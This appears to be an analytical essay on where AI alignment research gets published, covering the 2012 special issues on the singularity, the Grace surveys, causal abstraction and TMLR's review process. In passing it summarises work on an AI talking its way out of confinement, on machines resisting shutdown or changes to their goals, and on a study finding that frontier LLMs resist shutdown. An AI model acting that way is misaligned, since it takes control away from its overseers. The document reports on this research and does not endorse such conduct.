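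Delay alone cannot explain why alignment researchers seldom use journals. Authors can post a preprint the day they submit, so readers can use the result during review. Slow review then delays only the journal's approval and any corrections the referees request. Conferences with yearly deadlines also make authors wait, but researchers submit to them in large numbers.

The pattern of publication also doesn't seem to fit the idea that researchers avoid journals mainly because results go out of date. In that case, theorists would have the least reason to avoid journals, but *Researching Alignment Research* found that theoretical work tended to go to the Alignment Forum and applied work to arXiv. A shortage of suitable referees explains this better, as does the unfinished state of much of the theory.

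Slow review still causes some problems that a preprint can't solve. Referees may send their reports after the authors have moved on to other work, and may ask for new experiments on a model that few people still use. An acceptance may also come too late to help a researcher who is applying for jobs.

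## Which journals first published on the risks of AGI?

Some years before the Alignment Forum opened in 2018, a few journals published on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Futures* that people should give a substantial probability to machines outsmarting humans within 50 years. His reply to five commentators, *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, appeared in the same journal. But in *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) could list only a handful of academic discussions. Most of the debate had taken place in internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI.

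David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for work on consciousness, published a 59-page article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, more than seven times the length ICML now allows for the main body of a paper.

### Chalmers's argument

The idea came from the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine than people can, that machine could build a better one again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion", or singularity. Chalmers wanted to state this precisely enough that a critic would have to say which step was wrong:

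1. Within centuries there will be AI, here meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Within decades of AI+, there will be AI++, a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be AI++ within centuries, give or take one.

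Every step carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers thought active prevention or a lack of will was the most likely reason for the prediction to fail.

For the first step, he argued that the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to simulate. He also argued that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers should be able to do it faster. The second step requires a method of building AI that people can easily improve. Machine learning is probably such a method, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Sexual reproduction also creates intelligence, but it doesn't qualify because getting better at sex does not produce more intelligent children.

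The third step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of machines is better than the last by a factor δ. A hundredfold improvement then takes log<sub>δ</sub> 100 generations, or 49 if each generation is 10% better. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers discusses this case and calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. He offers only thin evidence against it, observing that a modest gap in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

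Chalmers argued that a superintelligent system could be dangerous without being hostile. If it valued scientific progress and was indifferent to people, he did not expect them to survive in the long run. He suggested giving the first systems values like ours and a strong dislike of building successors, so that researchers would have time to study each generation before the next. He also wanted to develop the systems inside simulated worlds. He thought this was worth doing with weaker systems but did not think it could contain an AI++, because people would have to observe the system for it to be any use, and it could work out what to show or tell them to get released.

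### The replies of 2012

Chalmers gave a talk on the singularity at a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. At a party at the end of the conference, he and Uziel Awret agreed that the topic would suit a special issue of the journal, as Awret (2012) recounts in the *Introduction*. Awret became guest editor, invited replies from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers and others, and also took submissions. He received enough papers for two issues.

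In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers estimated that about four of the 26 replies described a singularity as likely, eleven were sympathetic to the idea, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it outright. Only three dealt mainly with how to make the outcome good, the topic closest to alignment. Several others were about consciousness or personal identity, as one might expect in this journal.

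The AI researcher Drew McDermott disputed the third step. He argued that if each improvement is exponentially smaller than the one before, the series approaches a limit and never reaches AI++. Chalmers answered that his definitions ruled this out, because they required every generation to beat the last by at least a fixed amount. That is correct, but it leaves open whether machines could keep meeting that requirement. Chalmers conceded that he had no conclusive argument that they could, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 replies had examined the proportionality thesis. He added that speed alone might be enough. A machine that did the Manhattan Project's five years of work in one second would be far beyond us even if its reasoning were no better than a physicist's.

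Robin Hanson, an economist, objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that IQ scores were already rising by three points a decade and human culture was developing too, so superintelligence would arrive eventually without any explosion. Chalmers replied that 300 years at that rate adds only 90 IQ points, far less than the gap between a person and a mouse, and that Hanson had given no argument for a much faster rise. This was a little unfair, because Hanson had pointed to past accelerations, from a farming population that doubled about every thousand years to an industrial economy that doubled every fifteen years. But two or three such jumps are a weak basis for predicting another.

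They also disagreed about what to do. Hanson compared people and their intelligent machines to older and younger generations, who settle many of their conflicts through contracts such as pensions. He thought it safer to strengthen contract law than to try to guarantee a machine's values. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer far more powerful machines, or that the machines would have much reason to respect human courts. He concluded that Hanson's plan would itself need machines with suitable values. This seems right for a single system with overwhelming power, but less clearly right for a world of many competing systems that all depend on enforceable agreements, which is closer to what Hanson had in mind.

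The other two replies on safety made proposals that people still argue about. Ben Goertzel suggested building an "AI Nanny", a slightly superhuman system that would watch for attempts to build anything more capable and prevent them until people understood the risks. Chalmers worried that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time one was ready, somebody would probably have a stronger system that it could not control. Roman Yampolskiy analysed how to confine an AI, drawing on work in computer security from 1973, and held that people should never release one, even if they had reason to think it benign. Chalmers was not sure, because if someone was going to produce an unconfined system anyway, he preferred the first one to be benign.

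### Bostrom in *Minds and Machines*

The other important issue of 2012 came from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, held in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Vincent Müller, the guest editor, selected leading invited papers for *Minds and Machines* (Müller 2012). They appeared about eight months after the talks, which is fast for a journal. According to the conference's website, PT-AI, the papers passed two stages of review.

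Only one of the five articles listed in the issue, which was titled *Theory and Philosophy of AI*, was about risk from AGI. That article, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), presents two theses. The others covered subjects such as conscious robots and what counts as a computation.

The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could excel at all of these and have no goal except to count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate the digits of pi. Chalmers had leaned towards this view, which he associated with David Hume, but he took seriously Immanuel Kant's opposing idea that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brought rationality with it, an intelligence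 explosion might make machines more moral as well as more intelligent.

Bostrom argued that the thesis does not depend on Hume being right. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. Similarly, a machine might lack whatever faculty makes moral truths motivating and still be extremely good at achieving its goals. The thesis is about which machines are possible, not how likely people are to build them, though Bostrom does suggest that a goal like calculating pi would be easier to program than human values.

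The second is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims help achieve almost any goal. A machine that calculates pi has a reason to keep existing, because it can't calculate once it is switched off. It has a reason to resist changes to its goal, because a future version with another goal would stop calculating. More intelligence, better technology and more resources would also help it. Bostrom credits the underlying idea to two earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro.

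A modest goal may not prevent this. A machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to count them again and again. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the machine would have no reason to stop unless it had something better to do.

Bostrom allows for exceptions. A machine might change its own goals so that others would trust its promises, and one with equally powerful rivals might lose more than it gained by expanding. His most alarming conclusions, including the colonization of space, are about a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition. But he also warns more broadly that a machine may cooperate with people because cooperation serves its goal, and that its good behaviour doesn't guarantee it won't harm them if harming them later serves that goal better.

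### Why special issues?

A special issue helped mainly because its guest editor could find referees who knew the literature on intelligence explosions. A conference also supplied a batch of related papers and let the editor hear the arguments before choosing which papers to publish.

An issue could also print a speculative paper alongside work by established scholars. Müller placed Bostrom's article directly before one by Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticized AI research for 40 years. Dreyfus's article warned against mistaking early successes for first steps towards human-level intelligence. In his introduction to the issue, Müller called the idea of machines surpassing human intelligence "now acceptable".

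The drawback was that the same few people kept appearing. Bostrom wrote for both of the 2012 special issues, in one case as co-author of a reply to Chalmers. McDermott, Marcus Hutter and Carl Shulman, who also replied, had already commented on Chalmers's article before it came out. Awret thanks the contributors Goertzel and Arkady Plotnitsky for advice and discussions. None of this was improper, and the contributors did not all agree, since McDermott and Plotnitsky both rejected Chalmers's conclusion. But an author in such a small field was likely to know the editor, and probably the referees.

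Standards also varied. Bostrom thanks three anonymous referees, a normal number for a journal article. The replies to Chalmers were looser, and by his account four of the seven outright sceptics did not really engage with his argument. Because of a miscommunication with the editors, the version of record of McDermott's reply is a faulty draft rather than the text he meant to publish. Awret's introduction also gets a contributor's name wrong, calling Pamela McCorduck "Barbara" on one page.

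Later issues relied less on conferences. Logan and Braga edited one, *AI and the Singularity*, for the journal *Information*. Its publisher, MDPI, charges authors for open access. Yampolskiy, who had written on confinement for the 2012 symposium, was guest editor of another MDPI issue, in *Philosophies*, and submissions were open until December 2021. In his call for papers, *The Perils of Artificial Intelligence*, he promised work by leading AI safety researchers and invited "non-traditional and contrarian views". *Philosophies* used double-blind review, published each paper as soon as it was accepted, and charged a fee of 1,400 Swiss francs.

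An open call can bring in authors whom the guest editor has never met, but it also makes the editor's job harder. No one person could judge work on all 20 topics on Yampolskiy's list, which ranged from adversarial machine learning (the study of inputs designed to fool a model) to law, military AI and machines that tamper with their own rewards.

### Which articles lasted?

Of the articles from 2012, Bostrom's had the clearest influence on the field's vocabulary. Alignment researchers still use "orthogonality thesis" and "instrumental convergence" as standard terms, often without mentioning the article. The replies to Chalmers were later republished as a book, but none of them introduced terms as widely used as Bostrom's.

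More than a decade after the symposium, Thorstad treated Chalmers's article and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as leading philosophical defences of the singularity hypothesis. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argued that both rest on assumptions about growth that lack enough support. Chalmers had wanted the 2012 replies to examine a similar question. He later wrote on his web page *Papers on AI and Computation* that the argument "holds up pretty well".

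## What safety work have the established AI journals carried?

The 2012 special issues relied on guest editors to find suitable referees, but general AI journals such as JAIR and JMLR have since published safety research through their ordinary review. JAIR covers all of AI, from planning and logic to language models, while JMLR concentrates on machine learning. Both allow much longer papers than conferences do. In 2025, JAIR published a 48-page opinion poll of AI researchers, and JMLR published a 64-page mathematical theory of how to explain a neural network.

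### The Grace surveys

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In 2016 it asked 352 AI researchers when machines would outperform people, and JAIR published the results in 2018 as a 26-page "Viewpoint". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, before the journal version came out.

AI Impacts repeated the survey with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported both rounds in JAIR in October 2025. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had recently published in JMLR or at one of five leading conferences, and 15% took part. To avoid attracting mainly people who were worried about AI, the team described the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress" and did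 not mention risk. AI Impacts also paid respondents, typically $50.

The main question about timing came in two versions. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. Both groups were to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

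A gap of 69 years is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do everything a surgeon does can do the surgeon's job. Grace and colleagues did not know the reason for the gap but pointed out two differences between the questions. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupation question, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may have led them to give later dates.

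The format of the answers also mattered. Half the respondents said how many years it would take for an event to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within a set number of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and reported these median answers:

| What machines could do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within a set number of years |
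|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

In the most extreme case, people asked for a year gave full automation of occupations a 50% chance within 70 years, while people asked for a probability gave it only a 10% chance within 50 years.

A headline that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 therefore depends heavily on which question the journalist picked. Adamczewski found that the task figure had been reported far more widely than the occupation figure, and combined them into a single estimate, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The combined estimate is harder to quote selectively, but it falls between the two answers without explaining why they differ. It also uses the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean, and Adamczewski had very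 little confidence that this was an improvement. The advice to stop quoting a single year is more persuasive.

Respondents also gave a median probability of 5% to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes from advanced AI, such as human extinction. Their median answers to three more direct questions about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power were 5% or 10%. A common criticism is that people who worry about AI were more likely to take part. AI Impacts replied that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence against that bias, but the number may still be unreliable. Grace and colleagues cite another study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much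 lower when people first saw example odds for other unlikely events. The same effect could apply to AI researchers, though they may be harder to sway.

Changes between surveys are easier to interpret than any single figure, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost identical. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The 50% date for tasks barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year. Checking these comparisons requires the exact questions, the recruitment method and the tests for bias, all of which the JAIR article has room for in its appendices.

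Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) posted a preprint in January 2024, 21 months before the journal version appeared. Most of that delay came before JAIR received the manuscript on 10 May 2025. JAIR accepted it 90 days later, about as long as ICML takes to decide. By the time the article appeared, AI Impacts had run its next survey, which it later published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

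Some of the forecasts had aged badly. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems, yet by 2026 people were using AI to write so many papers on open problems that STOC changed its rules. Respondents also gave only a 10% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Their milestone is narrower, and they are six forecasters rather than thousands of researchers, but their prediction suggests that the JAIR article is now more useful as a record of opinion in 2023 than as a guide to the future.

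### A theory of explanation in JMLR

In the 2023 survey, only 20% of respondents thought it likely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find those reasons by working out which algorithm a neural network has learned. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a mathematical foundation for this work.

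A researcher can read every number inside a network without knowing what any of them is for. Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a simple algorithm, proposed as an explanation, is a faithful simplification of the network. Researchers intervene on both and compare the results.

For example, a researcher might suspect that a network adds three numbers by summing the first two, storing the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adding the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6, and those neurons should hold 3. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, copies the activity of those neurons, and pastes it into the run on 1, 2 and 3. If the guess is right, the neurons now hold 9 instead of 3, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If it still outputs 6, it must be getting the answer in some other way.

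One successful swap proves little, so the simple algorithm has to match the network for every intervention in a chosen set. If M is the network, M* is the algorithm and *i* is an intervention on the network, the condition is roughly

τ(M(*i*)) = M*(ω(*i*))

Here τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's terms, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and translating the resulting state must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

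Earlier versions of the theory covered interventions that fix the value of one part of a system or replace the rule that computes it. Geiger and colleagues generalized it to arbitrary changes to those rules. The preprint of the same paper (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) also describes many existing interpretability methods in the theory's terms. They include activation patching, which is the swap in the example, and steering, which changes a model's behaviour by pushing its internal activity in a chosen direction. Sharing these terms should make it easier to tell whether two methods test the same claim.

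The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* argues that definitions of this kind can accept a wrong explanation. In a simplified version of its example, a network receives two inputs that are either both 0 or both 1. The network copies the first input, while the proposed algorithm copies the second. They agree on every permitted input, so the algorithm counts as a valid abstraction. But if someone enters 1 and 0, the algorithm predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

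According to the post, the explanation is inadequate even if it was correct for the inputs it covered, because interpretability is supposed to reveal how a network computes its output, partly so that people can predict what it will do in new cases. This matters for safety because a model may behave well on familiar inputs and badly on others. Testing a wider range of inputs would expose the mistake in this example, but nobody can test every input to a large model, so researchers still have to judge how wide a range is enough.

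JMLR received the paper in January 2023, the authors revised it in December 2024, and the journal published it in May 2025, 28 months after submission. The delay probably did little harm, as with other theoretical work.

### Safety papers in JAIR in 2025

An opinion poll and a general theory both suit a journal that allows long articles and has no yearly deadline. To see whether they are typical, one can go through ML Anthology's *JAIR 2025*, which lists all 130 papers that JAIR published that year. Judging by their titles, about a dozen are directly about safety:

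| Kind of paper | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Literature survey | 3 | Red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), training on human preferences, machine ethics |
| Opinion poll | 1 | The Grace survey |
| Safe control and verification | 5 | Reinforcement learning with safety guarantees, mathematical checks on neural networks |
| Rewards and monitoring | 2 | Designing robust rewards, monitoring teams of AI agents |
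| Study of people's views | 1 | How people perceive deceptive behaviour by language models |

This count leaves out work on fairness and on explaining a model's output. A broader count would also include papers on AI policy in the Gulf states and on responsible research into AI consciousness.

The largest group of papers covers safe control and verification. A safe control paper might prove that a robot will never enter a forbidden area while it learns by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. Verification can show that small changes to an input will not change a network's answer. These are established subjects in AI, so JAIR should have little trouble finding referees for them.

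Literature surveys are also more common among the safety papers (three of twelve) than in the journal as a whole (11 of 130), though the numbers are too small to prove much. Journals suit surveys because a useful survey needs a lot of space and does not have to present a new result. Demand for space in journals may grow, since arXiv now accepts computer science surveys only after a journal or conference has accepted them. JAIR has a separate track for surveys, where it also published the Grace poll.

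None of the titles mentions a new experiment on how a current language model misbehaves or how to correct it. Some of the papers may still contain such experiments, and the list covers only one year of one journal. It doesn't show whether JAIR rejects this kind of work or seldom receives it. The second seems more likely, because an experiment on a language model can often fit within a conference's page limit, so researchers have little reason to write a longer version for JAIR.

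## How does Transactions on Machine Learning Research review safety papers?

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) publishes new experiments on how current language models misbehave, whereas none of the papers JAIR published in 2025 had a title announcing one. TMLR caters to the shorter manuscripts that researchers usually send to conferences. It puts technical correctness ahead of "subjective significance", so reviewers mainly judge whether a paper's claims are sound and should not reject it because its contribution is modest.

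### From submission to decision

Authors can submit at any time except during a winter break, which in 2025 began on 2 December and lasted five weeks. They upload an anonymous manuscript to the website OpenReview and suggest an action editor. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* and its instructions to editors and reviewers set out what happens next:

1. An editor-in-chief assigns the paper to an action editor within a week.
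2. The action editor has a week to check it, and can reject it if it is out of scope, if it looks unlikely to meet the criteria or if TMLR lacks reviewers with the right expertise. Otherwise the editor picks at least three reviewers and the paper becomes public, still without its authors' names.
3. Reviewers have two weeks to report, or four if the main text is longer than 12 pages. The authors see each review as it arrives. The other reviewers and the public see nothing until all the reviews are in, which keeps the reviews independent.
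4. Authors and reviewers discuss the paper in public for two to four weeks. The authors can upload as many revisions as they like, and outsiders can comment under their own names.
5. Each reviewer sends the action editor a recommendation. The editor then has about a week to accept the paper, accept it with minor revisions or reject it.

The first reports contain no score or recommendation, because TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* asks reviewers to keep an open mind during the discussion. ICML reviewers, by contrast, score the paper from the start. TMLR reviewers must list the changes they want and mark each as critical or merely helpful, so the authors know which unmet requests could lead to rejection.

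Rejected papers stay on OpenReview with their reviews, except for desk-rejected papers, which never appear there. Authors can resubmit a revised version as a new paper, unless they chose to put their names on the rejected one. TMLR does not take extended versions of conference papers, so authors have to choose between TMLR and a conference.

Anyone can volunteer to review a paper, and an action editor can invite a specialist from outside TMLR's pool for a single submission. Both options could help with alignment papers, because referees who know the literature are often hard to find. But TMLR tells editors to turn down volunteers whose profile is backed only by an unrecognizable personal email address. This keeps out fake reviewers, but probably also some independent alignment researchers.

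### The two acceptance questions

TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* gives editors two questions. The more important is whether the submission's claims are "supported by accurate and convincing evidence." The other is whether "some individuals in TMLR's audience" would be interested in the findings, and whether the paper explains them clearly.

If the evidence is too weak for a claim, the authors can strengthen the evidence or weaken the claim. In the imaginary manuscript on detecting false answers, the authors might claim that their method works on language models in general after testing it on one model with 1,000 trivia questions. If a reviewer objects, the authors could test four more models and add medical and legal questions, or they could keep the same experiments and claim only that the method catches false trivia answers from that one model. If a theorem holds only when the detector's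 errors are independent of each other, they could prove it without that condition or state the condition in the theorem.

Narrowing a paper's claims is risky at a conference, because a reviewer who then believes them may mark the paper down as insignificant. TMLR does not allow this. Its criteria deliberately avoid the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel", and a reviewer who is unsure whether anyone would be interested in a paper should assume that someone would. An editor could still reject some papers for lack of interest, and TMLR gives the example of a student report that reruns a published experiment and finds nothing of general use. But a systematic study of when the same method fails could meet the standard.

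Narrower claims are useful in safety research because a company that reads that a detector works on language models in general might rely on it for a model nobody has tested it on.

The current criteria also state that, "with current AI systems", a paper written by AI with little or no human involvement is unlikely to pass the second question. Authors may use language models as tools but are responsible for everything in the paper. Reviewers may use them too, as long as they read the paper themselves and form their own opinion.

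### How long does a decision take?

In 2024 the median paper of up to 12 pages waited 97 days for a decision, six days longer than the year before, according to Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *2024 TMLR Annual Report*. They compare this with two other venues, and ICML's timetable for 2026 gives a further comparison:

| Venue | Days | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| TMLR 2024, up to 12 pages | 97 (median) | Submission to decision, including discussion |
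| TMLR 2024, over 12 pages | 113 (median) | The same |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 126 | Submission to decision |
| ICML 2026 | 92 | Submission deadline to decision |
| JMLR 2021 | Over 200 (median) | Submission to first reviews and the editor's recommendation |

The JMLR figure is three years older than the TMLR one. It also leaves out any discussion with reviewers, which makes JMLR look faster than it is. But JMLR's papers are often much longer than 12 pages, so its reviewers have more to do.

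ICML takes 92 days to reach a decision and TMLR takes 97, so rolling review does not always bring a faster decision after submission. It does remove the wait for a deadline. If ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR spaced their deadlines evenly, a paper finished on a random day would wait two months on average before it could enter review.

TMLR aims for about nine weeks in total. Robertson (2026), in *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, checked the last part of that timetable against the public timestamps on OpenReview. For 4,865 papers, Robertson measured the time from the third review to the decision, for which TMLR allows five weeks. The median was 45.2 days, and 82.5% of papers took longer than 35. The median has hardly changed since 2023. (The post dates its data to February 2025, exactly a year before the post itself. Going by the monthly figures in the annual report, TMLR had received only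 about 4,000 submissions by then, and the audit starts from 5,844, so the data are probably from 2026.)

Most of the delay at TMLR seems to come before the third review, while editors look for reviewers and wait for their reports. The journal's timetable allows four weeks up to the third review and five weeks after it, or 63 days in total. The official median for short papers is 34 days longer than this, but the audit found a median overrun of only about 10 days after the third review. The comparison is rough, because medians do not subtract exactly and the audit mixes short and long papers from several years. Action editors had often complained to Cho and colleagues that responsive reviewers were hard to find.

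Robertson also found that papers with slow decisions were rejected about as often as those with fast ones. The rejection rate was 26.9% for papers decided in 15 to 35 days and 30.5% for those decided in 75 to 100 days. But a longer discussion could improve papers without changing how many are accepted, and timestamps don't measure that improvement, so Robertson goes too far in concluding that the extra wait "appears to be pure process latency".

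TMLR has plenty of action editors and reviewers by headcount. When it opened, *TMLR is now accepting submissions* (Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle, 2022) put its capacity at 150 submissions a month, with over 150 action editors and 1,500 reviewers. Submissions reached that level in 2024, and by December TMLR had 418 action editors and 2,026 reviewers. At the default limit of six reviews a year each, and three reviews per paper, those reviewers could handle nearly 340 submissions a month. TMLR is evidently short of reviewers who respond promptly, and perhaps of reviewers who know the subject.

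The annual submission limits that TMLR introduced in 2026 address the demand for reviews. Every author starts the year with a budget, and each submission uses an amount that depends on how many authors the paper has. The settings seem to allow two papers a year for someone who always writes alone and nine for someone who always has eight co-authors. Reviewers and action editors get double the budget. The doubling is a mild version of Halpern and Parkes's 2011 suggestion to ask authors for labour in exchange for review.

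### Which safety papers has TMLR published?

Two of them are large surveys. Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examined the flaws of a standard method for training language models to behave as people want. In the usual version, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to score well with the second. One flaw is that if people tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the model may learn to sound confident. Casper and colleagues also reviewed ways to improve or supplement the method, and proposed standards for auditing the resulting systems and disclosing how companies trained them. They thought safety needed several layers of protection.

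*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. They concern the scientific understanding of language models, the methods for developing and deploying them, and their place in society.

TMLR welcomes surveys that draw new connections, highlight trends or suggest open problems, so both papers suit it. But its first question is harder to apply to a research agenda than to an experiment. Reviewers can check whether a survey describes the literature accurately, but whether these 18 challenges matter most is a judgement the criteria do not require them to make.

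Researchers who write surveys have another reason to choose TMLR now that arXiv accepts surveys only after peer review. TMLR makes a submission public when the action editor sends it out for review, normally within a few weeks. Other researchers can therefore read a survey on OpenReview, without its authors' names, months before arXiv would take it.

The experimental work is more varied. The bibliographic database dblp lists just over 100 papers from the first weeks of 2026 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research, Volume 2026*. Judging by their titles, about ten are on safety:

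- Four are about adversarial attacks.
- Two are about safe reinforcement learning and the verification of robots.
- Two are about training models on human preferences.
- In one, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues study how a diverse group of raters responds to more and less severe safety problems.
- In another, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Weinstein-Raun, Schlatter and Ladish find that some leading language models resist being shut down when they have a task to finish.

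In the last of these, researchers looked in real systems for behaviour that Bostrom predicted in 2012 with his instrumental convergence thesis. A model that resists shutdown in a test may not have reasoned as Bostrom described, since it might have learned in training to finish tasks no matter what.

Ten in 100 is roughly the same share as JAIR's twelve in 130, but TMLR publishes far more papers. At that rate, the 908 papers it published in 2024 would include about 90 on safety, though a few weeks of titles are a weak basis for an annual estimate. New safety papers continued to appear later in the year, including SafeOR-Gym, a set of tests for safe reinforcement learning on practical planning problems, which TMLR's weekly digest listed in May 2026.

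### Papers that could cause harm

Some safety research is risky to publish, such as a new way to make a language model ignore its safety training. TMLR requires a potentially harmful paper to include a "Broader Impact Statement" that describes the risks and what could reduce them. The statement is optional for other papers. Reviewers must report any ethical concerns that it does not address. The action editor can make a better statement a condition of acceptance, or ask the editors-in-chief to bring in a reviewer with expertise in ethics. The editors-in-chief can withdraw a submission that contains unethical research, or retract the paper if TMLR has already published it.

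TMLR makes a paper public before its reviewers have read it, so the action editor's initial check is the only safeguard against releasing a working attack. The paper stays online even if it is later rejected. Early release makes little difference if the authors have already posted a preprint, as many do.

Authors also have to declare their funding and competing interests, but TMLR withholds these declarations from reviewers until after the decision. This protects the authors' anonymity, but it also means that reviewers may not know when a company has funded a paper that praises its own model.

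### Certifications and conference posters

Since TMLR accepts papers without judging their importance, it uses labels called certifications to highlight the ones that stand out. A Featured certification goes to work that a leading conference would probably choose for a talk. The Outstanding certification is TMLR's equivalent of a best paper award, and editors may give it a year or more after publication. Only three papers had received it by the end of 2024. TMLR also certifies exceptional surveys (28 in 2024) and studies that reproduce earlier work (22). In December 2025, TMLR announced in its daily digest a Featured certification for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, in which Gema, Hägele and colleagues study tasks where models do worse when they reason for longer.

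That paper also received the newer J2C certification, which lets its authors present it at a major conference. Many machine learning researchers would hesitate to choose a journal over a conference, because they would lose the chance to discuss their work with other attendees. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML had started a joint journal-to-conference track for JMLR papers in 2022. ICLR then ran its own trials with TMLR. For its 2025 conference, it began to consider papers without a Featured or Outstanding certification, and it invited 75 TMLR papers. Casper and colleagues' survey was a poster at ICLR 2025, two years after its publication.

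In October 2025, TMLR joined the joint track for presenting journal papers at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. *The NeurIPS/ICLR/ICML Journal-to-Conference Track*, by Engelhardt, Larochelle and Murray, says that a TMLR paper needs a J2C (journal-to-conference), Featured or Outstanding certification to qualify. The paper's reviewers and action editor decide whether it gets a J2C. The authors choose one of the three conferences and usually present a poster. The conference does not review the paper again or include it in its proceedings, so its only formal publication is in TMLR. Each conference has 150 places and grants every eligible request until the places run out. NeurIPS did not fill its places for December 2026.

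Studies that repeat other people's experiments have a separate route. Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR in 2018, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*. At first, participants picked a published paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. The best reports did more, for example by testing a paper's claims on new data. Such work rarely impresses conference reviewers, because it offers no new method and no record score. Since 2023 the challenge has sent its papers through TMLR, which requires neither, and in 2026 it became an official track at NeurIPS. TMLR must accept a paper before a committee checks that it suits the track, and a careful failure to reproduce a result counts as much as a success.

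Safety research could use more replication studies. For example, someone who repeated the single-run comparisons in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* ten times could publish the results in TMLR whether or not the differences held up.

### Is correctness enough?

One objection to TMLR is that acceptance does little to help readers choose what to read. In 2024 it accepted 69% of the papers that reached a decision after review, or 51% counting withdrawn and desk-rejected papers. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter. A paper can meet TMLR's criteria with a small, true claim that interests a handful of people, and someone trying to follow safety research cannot read hundreds of those a year.

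The acceptance rates exaggerate the difference in strictness, though. Authors can fix their papers during TMLR's discussion, so the 69% includes papers whose first versions deserved rejection. ICML would have rejected many of them because authors there cannot submit a corrected version in time.

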